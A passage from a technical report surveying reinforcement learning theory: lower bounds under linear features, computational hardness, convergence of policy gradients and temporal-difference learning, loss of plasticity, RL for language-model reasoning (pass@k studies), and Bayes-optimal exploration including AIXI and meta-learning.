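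However, adding features can destroy completeness. Suppose two actions at a junction lead to room 1 and room 2, and each room gives a reward of 1. One feature marks the junction and another marks both rooms. Any weighted sum of these features gives the two rooms the same value, so the Bellman equation gives both actions at the junction the same value, and the class is complete. Now add a feature that marks only room 2. The class then includes a function that values room 1 at 1 and room 2 at 5. Applying the Bellman equation to this function gives the two actions values of 1 and 5, but the actions have identical features, so no weighted sum can match both values. The class is no longer complete, even though the true Q∗ is as easy to represent as before.

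Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, consider this a major drawback for modern networks, which have far too many features to select by hand. A larger network reduces approximation error but can break the condition that limits statistical error.

Some researchers prefer to assume that the Q-function of every policy is linear in the features, because adding features never breaks this assumption. The junction example satisfies the assumption, since both actions there are worth 1 under any policy. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that a small modification, which skips certain states, turns such an MDP into a linear one. In the example, skipping the junction is enough, because the choice there doesn't affect reward.

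### The Decision-Estimation Coefficient

These conditions are sufficient for efficient learning, but a learner might also succeed without them. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, proposed a quantity that gives both lower and upper bounds on regret. Their Decision-Estimation Coefficient measures how much reward a learner must give up to obtain information. With λ as the weight on information, it is

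min over p, max over M of E[ regret of π in M − λ · D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ]

M̄ is the learner's current estimate of the environment, M is an environment that might be the true one, and p is the distribution from which the learner draws its policy π. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 2 and measures how differently the two environments respond to π. The coefficient is large if, for every choice of p, some possible environment gives the learner high regret while producing observations similar to those of M̄.

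In the hidden-action example, no action in M̄ gives a reward, and one of the m actions in M gives a reward of 1. Any distribution p gives some action a probability of at most 1/m. If that is the hidden action, the regret is at least 1 − 1/m. The expected distance is at most 2/m, because the environments differ only when the learner takes that action. The coefficient is therefore at least 1 − (1 + 2λ)/m. If m = 10¹², it stays above 0.99 for λ up to nearly five billion.

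Total regret over T episodes is at least about min(λ, T × the coefficient), with λ chosen to make this as large as possible. The exact theorem compares M̄ only with similar environments. Ignoring constants, the bound implies that the learner with 10¹² actions makes almost no progress for billions of episodes. With ten ordinary actions, the coefficient is about 10/λ, and the same formula gives a minimum regret of about √(10T), or 100 over 1,000 episodes.

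For tasks with a linear Q∗, Foster and colleagues obtain a lower bound of order 2ᵈ in general and of order d when everything is deterministic, which agrees with the earlier results. Their upper bound has an extra term for the difficulty of estimating the environment. When the number of candidate environments is finite, this term is the logarithm of that number. It is about 100,000 if the candidates are all the settings of a network with 4,481 weights of 32 bits each. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) reduces this term for some methods that learn values instead of models, but describes the gap between the bounds as still largely unsolved.

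### Enough data but too much computation

A learner can have enough data to identify a good policy and still need an impractical amount of computation to find it. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied tasks with deterministic transitions, a constant number of actions and linear optimal values. They proved that polynomially many samples are enough to identify a good policy in these tasks, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can find one unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

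The proof turns a logical formula with at most one solution into an MDP. Each state sets every variable to true or false, and each action flips one variable in the first clause that fails. The agent earns more for reaching the solution quickly, so the optimal value depends on how many variables differ from the solution. This count is a weighted sum of the current settings, with weights that depend on the solution. If the optimal value is a low-degree polynomial of this count, then the value is linear in products of a few settings. For 100 variables and degree 2, this takes only 5,051 features.

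In the 3-SAT MDPs of the previous section, small networks could not represent Q∗, assuming TC⁰ ≠ NP. Here the features are known and suitable weights exist for each formula, but finding those weights amounts to solving the formula.

The argument again requires noisy rewards. Using a fast learning algorithm to solve a formula means simulating the MDP without knowing the solution. The transitions are easy to compute, but the final reward depends on the solution. If that reward is almost always 0, the simulation can return 0 every time. This doesn't work with deterministic rewards, and Kane, Lovett and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that solving the problem then takes only about d × H operations.

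In the same paper, they obtained a stronger bound by making the final rewards exponentially rare. If no randomised algorithm can solve 3-SAT substantially faster than exponential time, learning takes longer than exp(d^¼) or exp(H^¼), whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This bound grows slowly at first, since the exponent is only 10 at d = H = 10,000. The best algorithms they know take about exp(d) or exp(√H).

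Assuming that more policies have linear Q-functions helps only if the assumption covers enough of them. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) studies the case where every policy in a given set has a linear Q-function and the learner must match the best policy in the set. The problem is NP-hard if the set contains policies that pick the highest-scoring action. If it contains softmax policies, which convert scores into probabilities as many networks do, the problem takes time nearly exponential in d^⅓, under the same assumption about 3-SAT. Both results hold even if the learner has a simulator that can start from any state, although such a simulator makes efficient computation possible when every policy has a linear Q-function.

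Ke and colleagues removed the need for a simulator when transitions are deterministic, while allowing random rewards and random starting states. The difficulty is that each recorded total reward depends on the policy that followed, and the policy keeps changing. Their algorithm deals with this as follows:

1. It checks whether existing data determine the value of every action in the current state accurately enough.
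2. If they do, it takes the action with the highest estimated value and keeps that choice for good. Otherwise, it tries an action whose value is still uncertain.
3. After the episode, it finds the last step at which it tried an uncertain action and stores only the total reward from that step onwards.

After that step the agent visited only well-explored states, where the policy no longer changes, so the stored total remains a valid sample. Regret over T episodes is about √(d²H⁶T), ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten features (d = 10) and ten steps per episode (H = 10), the average regret per episode falls to 1 out of a possible 10 after about 100 million episodes. A theoretically efficient algorithm can therefore still need a great deal of experience.

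*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) treats deterministic transitions under Bellman completeness and explains why Bellman completeness alone does not make the computation easy. Algorithms usually encourage exploration by adding a bonus for unfamiliar actions. The standard bonuses are quadratic in the features, so the targets are no longer linear after one application of the Bellman equation. Methods that avoid these bonuses need few samples but have to solve intractable optimisation problems.

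### Hard instances and ordinary tasks

Networks have learned to play games and control simulated robots, but Du and colleagues reject the objection that these lower bounds concern contrived tasks. They point out that almost any random choice of features makes their tree hard, so the difficulty doesn't depend on a carefully chosen representation. But random features contain no information about the task, whereas training shapes a network's features to fit it.

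The tree is also unusual because it gives no reward until the end. If every correct turn earned a reward of 1/49, an agent could test one turn at a time and would make at most 49 mistakes. Few tasks reward every correct step, but many give some sign of progress. Demonstrations can replace such signs, and so can pretraining on human behaviour if it makes good actions likely from the start.

Determinism may also explain why networks succeed. Ke and colleagues observe that many standard benchmarks, including classic control problems, MuJoCo robots and Atari games in their basic form, are random mainly in how they start. This explanation fits the theory better than the claim that networks succeed simply because they can represent good value functions, but it is incomplete because Du and colleagues' tree is also deterministic. Ke and colleagues tried their algorithm on standard control tasks to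 show that it is practical and that freezing the policy matters, but they did not test whether determinism explains the success of ordinary deep learning.

Wang and colleagues prove that, with a linear Q∗ and a fixed gap, polynomially many episodes are enough if no policy's losses are concentrated in very rare states. Their own hard task doesn't meet this condition, because some policies lose reward only in states they reach with exponentially small probability. A game in which a bad policy does badly most of the time could meet it, but a task with rare disasters might not.

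Researchers can check some of these conditions on real tasks. Steier proposes fitting a linear value function to data from a random policy and measuring how far it departs from the Bellman equation on new data. If this error grows with the horizon, the features are unsuitable for the linear guarantees. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a random policy may never reach the states that matter. In the 50-level tree, a million random episodes would almost certainly contain no reward, so a value function equal to zero everywhere would pass with zero error.

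An agent that does well on a benchmark may also have needed a lot of experience to learn it. Du and colleagues cite the deep Q-network, an early system that learned to play Atari games from the screen and needed millions of samples for some of them.

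## Whether gradient training reaches an optimal policy

A network may fail to learn an optimal policy even when it can represent one and has enough data to identify it. To isolate this optimisation error, theorists usually give each state-action pair its own parameter, so that some parameter settings come arbitrarily close to an optimal policy, and assume that the learner can compute exact gradients. The learner then has nothing to estimate, so any shortfall comes from the training procedure.

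A policy-gradient method changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. Recent proofs guarantee that such methods reach the best policy in some settings, though the number of steps can be enormous. According to Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, researchers long thought this could not be guaranteed, because expected reward is not a concave function of the parameters.

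### A slot machine with two arms

A slot machine has one arm that pays 1 and another that pays 0. The policy has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and the softmax formula turns them into the probability of choosing the better arm:

p = e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂)

The expected reward is also p. Its derivatives are p(1 − p) with respect to θ₁ and −p(1 − p) with respect to θ₂. Both have magnitude 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.000999 at p = 0.001, about 250 times smaller. They are just as small at p = 0.999, so a nearly perfect policy and a nearly worthless one can have gradients of the same size.

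At a learning rate of 0.4, each step raises θ₁ − θ₂ by 0.8·p(1 − p), so the number of steps needed to reach p = 0.5 is roughly proportional to 1/p₀, where p₀ is the starting value of p. The last column shows the natural gradient, a variant explained below.

| Starting probability of the better arm | Gradient | Steps to reach one half | Steps with natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | about 17 | 6 |
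| 0.001 | 0.001 | about 1,270 | 18 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | about 1.25 million | 35 |

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the corresponding formula for an MDP. The gradient for action a in state s is

d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) is the discounted share of time the policy spends in s, π(a|s) is the probability of the action and A(s, a) is its advantage. An action can have a large advantage and still produce almost no gradient, either because the policy rarely chooses it or because the policy rarely reaches the state.

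Their example of rare visits is a chain of H + 2 states with four actions, one of which leads towards the only reward. The parameters are the action probabilities, so the factor π(a|s) drops out of the gradient. If the right action has a probability below one quarter everywhere and H = 600, the gradient at the start is at most 3⁻¹⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷², although the policy's value is at least 75 below the optimum. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions don't help. Algorithms designed for exploration can solve the same chain with a polynomial amount of experience, so the difficulty lies in following the gradient.

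### Convergence that can take longer than exponential time

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, despite these flat regions, training with softmax policy gradients makes the value of every state converge to the optimal value V∗. The theorem assumes a finite MDP with one parameter per state and action, exact gradients, a learning rate of at most (1 − γ)³/8, and a positive probability of starting in each state.

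The proof shows that the value of each state never falls during training, so it approaches some limit. If some action still had a positive advantage in this limit, its probability would have to tend to zero, because the gradient tends to zero. Some parameter in that state would then have to grow without bound. The hardest part of the proof shows that gradient ascent cannot lead to this outcome.

The theorem doesn't limit the number of steps. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that it could be exponential, and Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved a stronger result. For every γ between 0.96 and 1, they construct MDPs with at most three actions per state in which training needs at least

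(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where the best achievable value in the main states is close to 1. Here η is the learning rate, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The horizon 1/(1 − γ) appears in an exponent of an exponent. Training starts from a uniform policy and from every state with equal probability, so neither a bad start nor unreachable states can explain the delay.

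The main states form a chain. In each, the agent can leave for a reward of about 0.5 or continue through the earlier states for a total of nearly 1. Continuing gives more reward only if the policy also acts well in those earlier states, which it does not do at first, so gradient ascent lowers the probability of continuing. By the time the policy has improved in the earlier states, this probability is tiny and recovers as slowly as for the slot machine. Meanwhile, the probability of continuing keeps falling in the states further along the chain.

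The delays compound because the number of steps each state needs is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the number needed by the state two places before it. If one state needs a million steps, the states two, four and six places later need about 10⁹, 3 × 10¹³ and 2 × 10²⁰, ignoring constants. These MDPs are unusual, however, because the number of states must be at least proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is 10¹² at γ = 0.99, and Li and colleagues tuned the rewards so that good actions look bad until late in training. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence but does not show that training is this slow on ordinary tasks.

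### Natural gradients and regularisation

The natural policy gradient rescales the ordinary gradient so that the factors d(s) and π(a|s) cancel. Its update multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η·A(s, a)/(1 − γ)) and then normalizes the probabilities to add up to 1. For the slot machine, θ₁ − θ₂ rises by 0.4 per step no matter how small p is, which explains the last column of the table.

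Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a large enough learning rate, this method comes within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. For example, when γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100, and the method comes within 1 of the optimum in at most 20,000 steps. The widely used algorithms TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) build on the natural gradient.

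An exact natural gradient uses the advantages of actions that the policy almost never tries. An agent that learns from its own samples has to estimate these advantages, and Mei and colleagues show that this can reverse the comparison. Suppose two arms give rewards of 1 and 0.8, and the policy starts by choosing each with probability 0.5. Whenever the agent pulls an arm, the sampled natural gradient raises that arm's parameter by 0.4 times the reward divided by the arm's probability. If the agent pulls the worse arm first, that arm's probability rises to 0.65, and a second pull raises it to 0.76. The probability keeps rising with each such pull, and in about 13 per cent of runs the agent never tries the better arm.

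The ordinary gradient is safer here because its steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. Mei and colleagues prove that with sampled gradients it converges to the best arm in probability. They also prove that a method with no outside information about which arm is best can either reach the optimum with certainty, with a shortfall that shrinks no faster than 1/t after t steps, or converge faster but sometimes fail. They assume that each arm gives a fixed reward, so these results might not hold when rewards are noisy.

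Regularisation adds a term to the objective that penalises nearly deterministic policies. For the slot machine, a log barrier adds (λ/2)·(log p + log(1 − p)), whose gradient for θ₁ is λ(½ − p). With λ = 0.1, this gradient is 0.05 at p = 0.001, fifty times the gradient from the reward. The barrier also shifts the optimum, so training settles at p = 0.95 instead of 1. With λ = 0.01, training settles at 0.995, but the added gradient at the start is only a tenth as large.

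With a log barrier, Agarwal and colleagues obtain a bound on the number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states and actions, the horizon and 1/ε. The bound is still very loose, exceeding 11 billion steps for three states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1.

Practitioners more often add the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over actions, to the training objective. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, survey results on combining this with natural gradients. If the entropy term has weight τ, the new optimum is worth at most τ·log|A|/(1 − γ) less than the true one, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.07. For these values, one of the bounds they report guarantees a policy within 0.01 of the new optimum in 93 steps with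 exact gradients.

### How value learning can diverge

Many agents learn a value function instead of adjusting the policy directly. In temporal-difference learning, an agent that moves from state s to s′ and receives reward r shifts its estimate V̂(s) towards r + γV̂(s′). For a function with weights w, the update is

w ← w + α · [ r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s) ] · ∇V̂(s)

where α is the learning rate and ∇V̂(s) is the gradient of the estimate with respect to the weights. The target contains the agent's own estimate, a practice known as bootstrapping. The update ignores the fact that changing w also moves the target, so it isn't gradient descent on a fixed error, and nothing guarantees that the error falls.

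A two-state example adapted from one by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy shows what can happen. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The estimates are w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. The true values are zero, so w = 0 is exactly right. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the updates are:

- At state 1, w becomes w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w.
- At state 2, w becomes w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − 2w) × 2 = 0.96w.

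If the data contain both states equally often, each pair of updates multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.96, or about 1.037. After 100 pairs, an initial w of 1 has grown to about 37, and it keeps growing. This happens because raising the estimate for state 1 towards its target raises the target by even more, not because of noise or approximation error.

Divergence here requires three ingredients, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the deadly triad:

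- Bootstrapping. If the agent used the actual total of later rewards as its target, the target would always be zero and w would shrink.
- Function approximation. With a separate number for each state, the estimate for state 2 would shrink to zero and the estimate for state 1 would follow.
- Off-policy data, meaning data whose states appear in different proportions from those the policy would produce. An agent that follows the policy for ten steps visits state 2 nine times for each visit to state 1, which multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.96⁹, or about 0.75.

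Deep Q-learning programs often keep the target fixed for a while, fit the network to it, and then update it. This doesn't help here, because with equal data from both states, the best fit to targets computed from w is 1.2γw. The estimates therefore grow with every round whenever γ exceeds 5/6. At γ = 0.9, for example, each round multiplies w by 1.08.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that temporal-difference learning converges for linear value functions when the data come from the policy being evaluated. They also showed that it can diverge for non-linear functions, even with such data. Deep Q-networks combine temporal-difference learning with non-linear functions and data from other policies, yet they often learn well. The examples of divergence therefore show that it is possible, but not how common it is.

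### Very wide networks

Most of these convergence proofs concern tables or linear functions. One way to extend them to neural networks is to make the network extremely wide. Suppose the output is the sum of m hidden units divided by √m. If every unit changes by 1/√m in the same direction, the output changes by 1. With a million units, each weight needs to move only about 0.001 to produce that change. When the weights move so little, the output is almost a linear function of them, so theorems about linear functions nearly apply.

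In this "lazy" regime, however, the network's features stay close to the random ones it started with, and training only changes how the network combines them. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL Perceptron* that learning features from data is essential for generalising well from inputs with many dimensions. Proofs in the lazy regime therefore leave out much of what makes neural networks useful. Another approach to very wide networks, the mean-field limit, lets the features change and also gives global convergence, but its equations are hard to solve.

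Patel and colleagues study a much smaller model that they can solve. A single-layer network makes a series of two-way choices, and a hidden "teacher" network defines the correct ones. With 12 choices and a reward only when all are correct, a random learner succeeds on average once in 4,096 episodes, so learning starts slowly. Two equations closely predict the average learning curve. The model also predicts that stricter conditions for reward slow learning but improve final accuracy, and Patel and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the video games Bossfight and Pong. To make the mathematics tractable, they assume that actions do not affect later observations, which removes a central difficulty of sequential decisions.

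### A guarantee for networks with limited memory

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, combine several of these ideas. Their agent sees only the last ℓ actions and observations. A deep ReLU network estimates Q by temporal-difference learning on data from the current policy, and a natural-gradient update then improves the policy. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

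- States, observations and actions are finite in number, and rewards are bounded.
- Old information fades. If two histories agree on their last ℓ steps, the belief states they produce differ by at most (1 − ρ)^ℓ, for some ρ between 0 and 1.
- On average over training, the current policy visits the situations that the best limited-memory policy would visit often enough.
- Good weights exist within a fixed distance of the initial ones. The algorithm keeps the weights within such a distance throughout training.

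If N is the total number of interactions, total regret then grows at most in proportion to N^(5/6), ignoring logarithms. The bound on average regret falls as N^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many interactions. After a million interactions, it is 0.1 times a constant. At ρ = 0.5, a window of seven steps is long enough for this bound.

The required width is N² for networks with up to 24 inputs, and greater for networks with more inputs. For a million interactions, this means 10¹² units per layer and 10²⁴ weights between consecutive layers, far more than any existing network has. The result shows that neural value learning can converge under partial observation, but it does not explain why networks of practical size succeed.

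The assumption about fading information also excludes some simple memory tasks, such as the corridor problem from the start of this report, where the sign at the entrance still determines the best action at the junction. The assumption about visits rules out the exploration problem that makes the gradient vanish on Agarwal and colleagues' chain.

Huang and colleagues also tested their method on a maze with 11 locations and 7 distinct observations. With a window of one step, their method and two standard ones all did badly. With two or four steps, their method was more stable than Q-learning and learned faster than a standard actor-critic method, which trains a policy and a value function together. Four steps gave little improvement over two.

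### Losing the ability to learn

Convergence theorems usually treat the network's ability to learn as constant. In practice, a network can become worse at learning new tasks even if it hasn't forgotten old ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrates this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, then a new pair, and so on for thousands of tasks. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. The tasks did not get harder, so the decline reflects a change in the network. Penalising large weights and adding small random changes to them reduced the decline, as did continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a small fraction of little-used units.

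Reinforcement learning is prone to the same problem even in a fixed environment, because the agent's data change whenever its policy does. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained deep Q-networks and a more elaborate version called Rainbow on a changing sequence of Atari games, and both lost much of their ability to learn.

Inactive units are one possible cause of the loss of plasticity. The courier's network at the start of this report could not learn because both its ReLU units output zero for every input and so received no gradient. Training on one game can leave units inactive before the next begins. Replacing each ReLU with a pair, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), keeps one of them active unless x is exactly zero. This change reduced the loss of plasticity but did not stop new learning from interfering with old skills.

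Inactive units only partly explain the loss of plasticity, and *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites other work that attributes it to changes in the curvature of the training objective. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) presents theory and experiments in which deep networks without non-linear units keep their plasticity. Such networks can compute only linear functions, so the paper proposes a compromise in which each unit outputs both the sine and the cosine of its input. The two curves are never flat at the same point, so some gradient always gets through.

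### Does reinforcement learning teach language models new solutions?

The gradient can also be small when training language models, as it was for the slot machine. Many developers train models on mathematics and programming problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm, the model writes several answers to each problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

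*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every answer in the group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no gradient. With eight answers per problem and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, this happens 99.2 per cent of the time. When one answer succeeds, its advantage is large, about 2.6, so the learning signal for hard problems is rare but not always weak.

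Reinforcement learning may teach a model new solutions, or it may only make the model choose solutions it could already produce. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, and training raises the success rate to 90 per cent on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 5 to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

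*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

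Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and for 5 of 6 on AIME (excluding one unclear case). The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, since a program must pass every test.

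They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could already produce them, though they checked only two problems. Lower diversity explains part of the decline in pass@k, but sampling more randomly from the trained model did not close the gap. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions outperformed its base model at every k.

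Longer training has given different results. In a 2025 project called ProRL, a team at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and other tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training could have this effect.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if we ask how improbable a solution must be under the base model to count as new. A softmax output gives every possible text some probability, so the base model can in principle produce any solution. But a solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing in 256 attempts, so pass@256 would usually count the problem as unsolved.

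Such a solution is also hard to reinforce. When Yue and colleagues compared algorithms, they used 2,000 training problems and sampled eight answers to each of 128 problems per step. At a constant success rate of 1 in 10,000, the first correct answer to a given problem would take about 19,500 steps on average. Training can reach it sooner if progress on easier problems raises that rate.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) analyses this dependence on the base model theoretically. It studies a simplified version of language-model training in which the learner can use the base model only by sampling from it. Coverage measures how much probability the base model gives to near-optimal answers. Poor coverage need not increase the amount of reward data needed, but it sets a minimum computing time for every algorithm of this kind, because the learner must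 generate enough samples to find a good answer.

Under further assumptions, exploring an answer piece by piece can weaken this limit. If a good answer has 100 tokens and the base model gives each one a probability of 0.9, the model produces the whole answer about once in 38,000 samples. A learner that could recognise good partial answers would need only a few attempts per token.

Cai and colleagues tried to overcome poor coverage with a small amount of teaching. They sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find problems that the model rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then ran GRPO. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

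The gain is evidence that a lack of successful samples held back ordinary training. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning discovers solutions by itself, because the teacher supplied examples of the missing reasoning. The main comparison also lacks a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it does not show how much of the gain came from those solutions and how much from the reinforcement learning that followed.

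## Optimal behaviour in an environment the agent does not yet know

The policy-gradient methods of the last section learn by changing weights over many episodes. An agent can also learn within a single episode, with its weights fixed, if it remembers what it has seen and acts on it. It then has to decide how much reward to give up now to find out what would earn more later. Bayesian decision theory gives an exact answer, given a probability for each environment the agent might be in.

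### Belief states

An unknown environment is a special case of a POMDP in which part of the hidden state, the identity of the environment, never changes. The agent's belief state assigns a probability b(θ) to each candidate environment θ. It starts as a prior distribution, and Bayes' rule updates it after each action a and observation o:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means we rescale the results to add up to 1. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward averaged over the prior. Its value function satisfies the Bellman equation with belief states in place of states. The value of an action therefore includes the value of what the agent will know afterwards, so the agent needs no separate bonus for exploring.

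### A slot machine with two uncertain arms

Suppose each arm of a slot machine pays 1 with a fixed but unknown probability and otherwise pays nothing. If every probability is equally likely at first, the belief about an arm after s successes and f failures is a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, and the expected chance of success on the next pull is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The order of the results does not matter, so the counts of successes and failures for each arm form a complete belief state. With two arms, the roughly one trillion possible histories of 20 pulls lead to only 1,771 different sets of counts.

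Suppose arm A has paid 5 times in 9 pulls and nobody has tried arm B. The expected chance of success is 6/11, or 0.545, for A and 0.5 for B. With one pull left, A is the better choice. With two pulls left, B is the better first choice:

| First pull | After a success | After a failure | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A again (7/12) | A or B (1/2) | 6/11 + 6/11 × 7/12 + 5/11 × 1/2 = 1.091 |
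| B | B again (2/3) | back to A (6/11) | 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 6/11 = 1.106 |

Another pull of A cannot improve the next decision, because A will look at least as good as B whatever the outcome. A success on B reveals a better option, and a failure does little harm because the agent can return to A.

An agent that knew both probabilities would always pull the better arm and earn 1.318 on average. The Bayes-optimal agent earns 0.212 less, and no agent without that knowledge can do better on average. After a few unlucky pulls, the Bayes-optimal agent may permanently abandon the better arm, because it expects testing that arm again to lose more reward than it gains.

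Exact solutions become harder to compute as the number of possible beliefs grows. Most problems have no shortcut, but bandits with independent arms and discounted rewards can be solved using the Gittins index. An arm's index is the guaranteed reward per pull that would be just as attractive as the option of playing that arm. The optimal policy pulls the arm with the highest index.

### Thompson sampling

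Thompson sampling is a simpler rule that draws one environment at random from the current belief and takes the action that would be optimal in it. In the example, B is better than A with probability 5/11, so the rule pulls B about 45 per cent of the time, even when only one pull is left and its result cannot inform a later choice.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose one of 100 doors always gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. The agent has ten turns and can use one of them to look up the right door. A Bayes-optimal agent looks it up and earns 9. Thompson sampling never does, because it always acts as if it already knew the right door, and an agent that knew would have no reason to look it up. It opens one door after another and earns 0.55 on average.

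Thompson sampling remains popular because it is much easier to compute, and in ordinary bandits its average regret per pull tends to zero over long runs.

### AIXI and the choice of prior

AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, is the limiting case of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the Bayesian agent for a mixture of all computable environments. Each environment has a prior weight of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A 10-bit environment therefore gets about a million times the weight of a 30-bit one.

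No computer can run AIXI, because computing K would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them.

Another objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or formally on the universal Turing machine that runs it. This hardly matters for prediction. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that a predictor with this kind of prior makes a limited number of errors on any deterministic computable sequence. Changing the language changes that limit only by a constant.

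Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has no such protection, because a bad prior can stop the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct the prior. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.1. The prior assigns a 99 per cent probability to pulling arm B ending all rewards, and a 1 per cent probability to B always giving a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying with A is worth 1 and trying B is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore never tries B, even if B is safe. A predictor with the same prior would correct its error after watching someone else pull B once.

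Leike and Hutter considered a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The scores depend on the language used to measure simplicity. AIXI scores close to the minimum under some languages, and any given computable policy can score close to the maximum under a suitable one. They conclude that this undermines all the existing optimality results for AIXI. Requiring a "natural" language doesn't solve the problem, because judging one language by another only moves the choice to the second language, as Leike points out in his thesis. Adding Thompson sampling eases AIXI's lack of exploration, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

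### Training a network on many tasks

For a neural network, the designer can supply a prior through the choice of training tasks. In memory-based meta-learning, a network with memory trains on many tasks drawn from a distribution. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that the best possible result of this training is a Bayes-optimal agent. Their argument has five premises:

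1. Each training episode uses a task drawn at random from the distribution, and nobody tells the network which one.
2. The network starts every episode in the same memory state, and its weights stay fixed until the episode ends. Anything it learns about the current task must therefore come from its observations and pass through its memory.
3. Training maximises average reward over the sampled episodes. With enough episodes, this average approaches the expected reward under the task distribution.
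4. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises the same quantity, with the task distribution as its prior.
5. The network can represent a policy that maximises this quantity, and training finds one.

It follows that the trained network acts Bayes-optimally on tasks from the distribution, even if nothing in it applies Bayes' rule explicitly.

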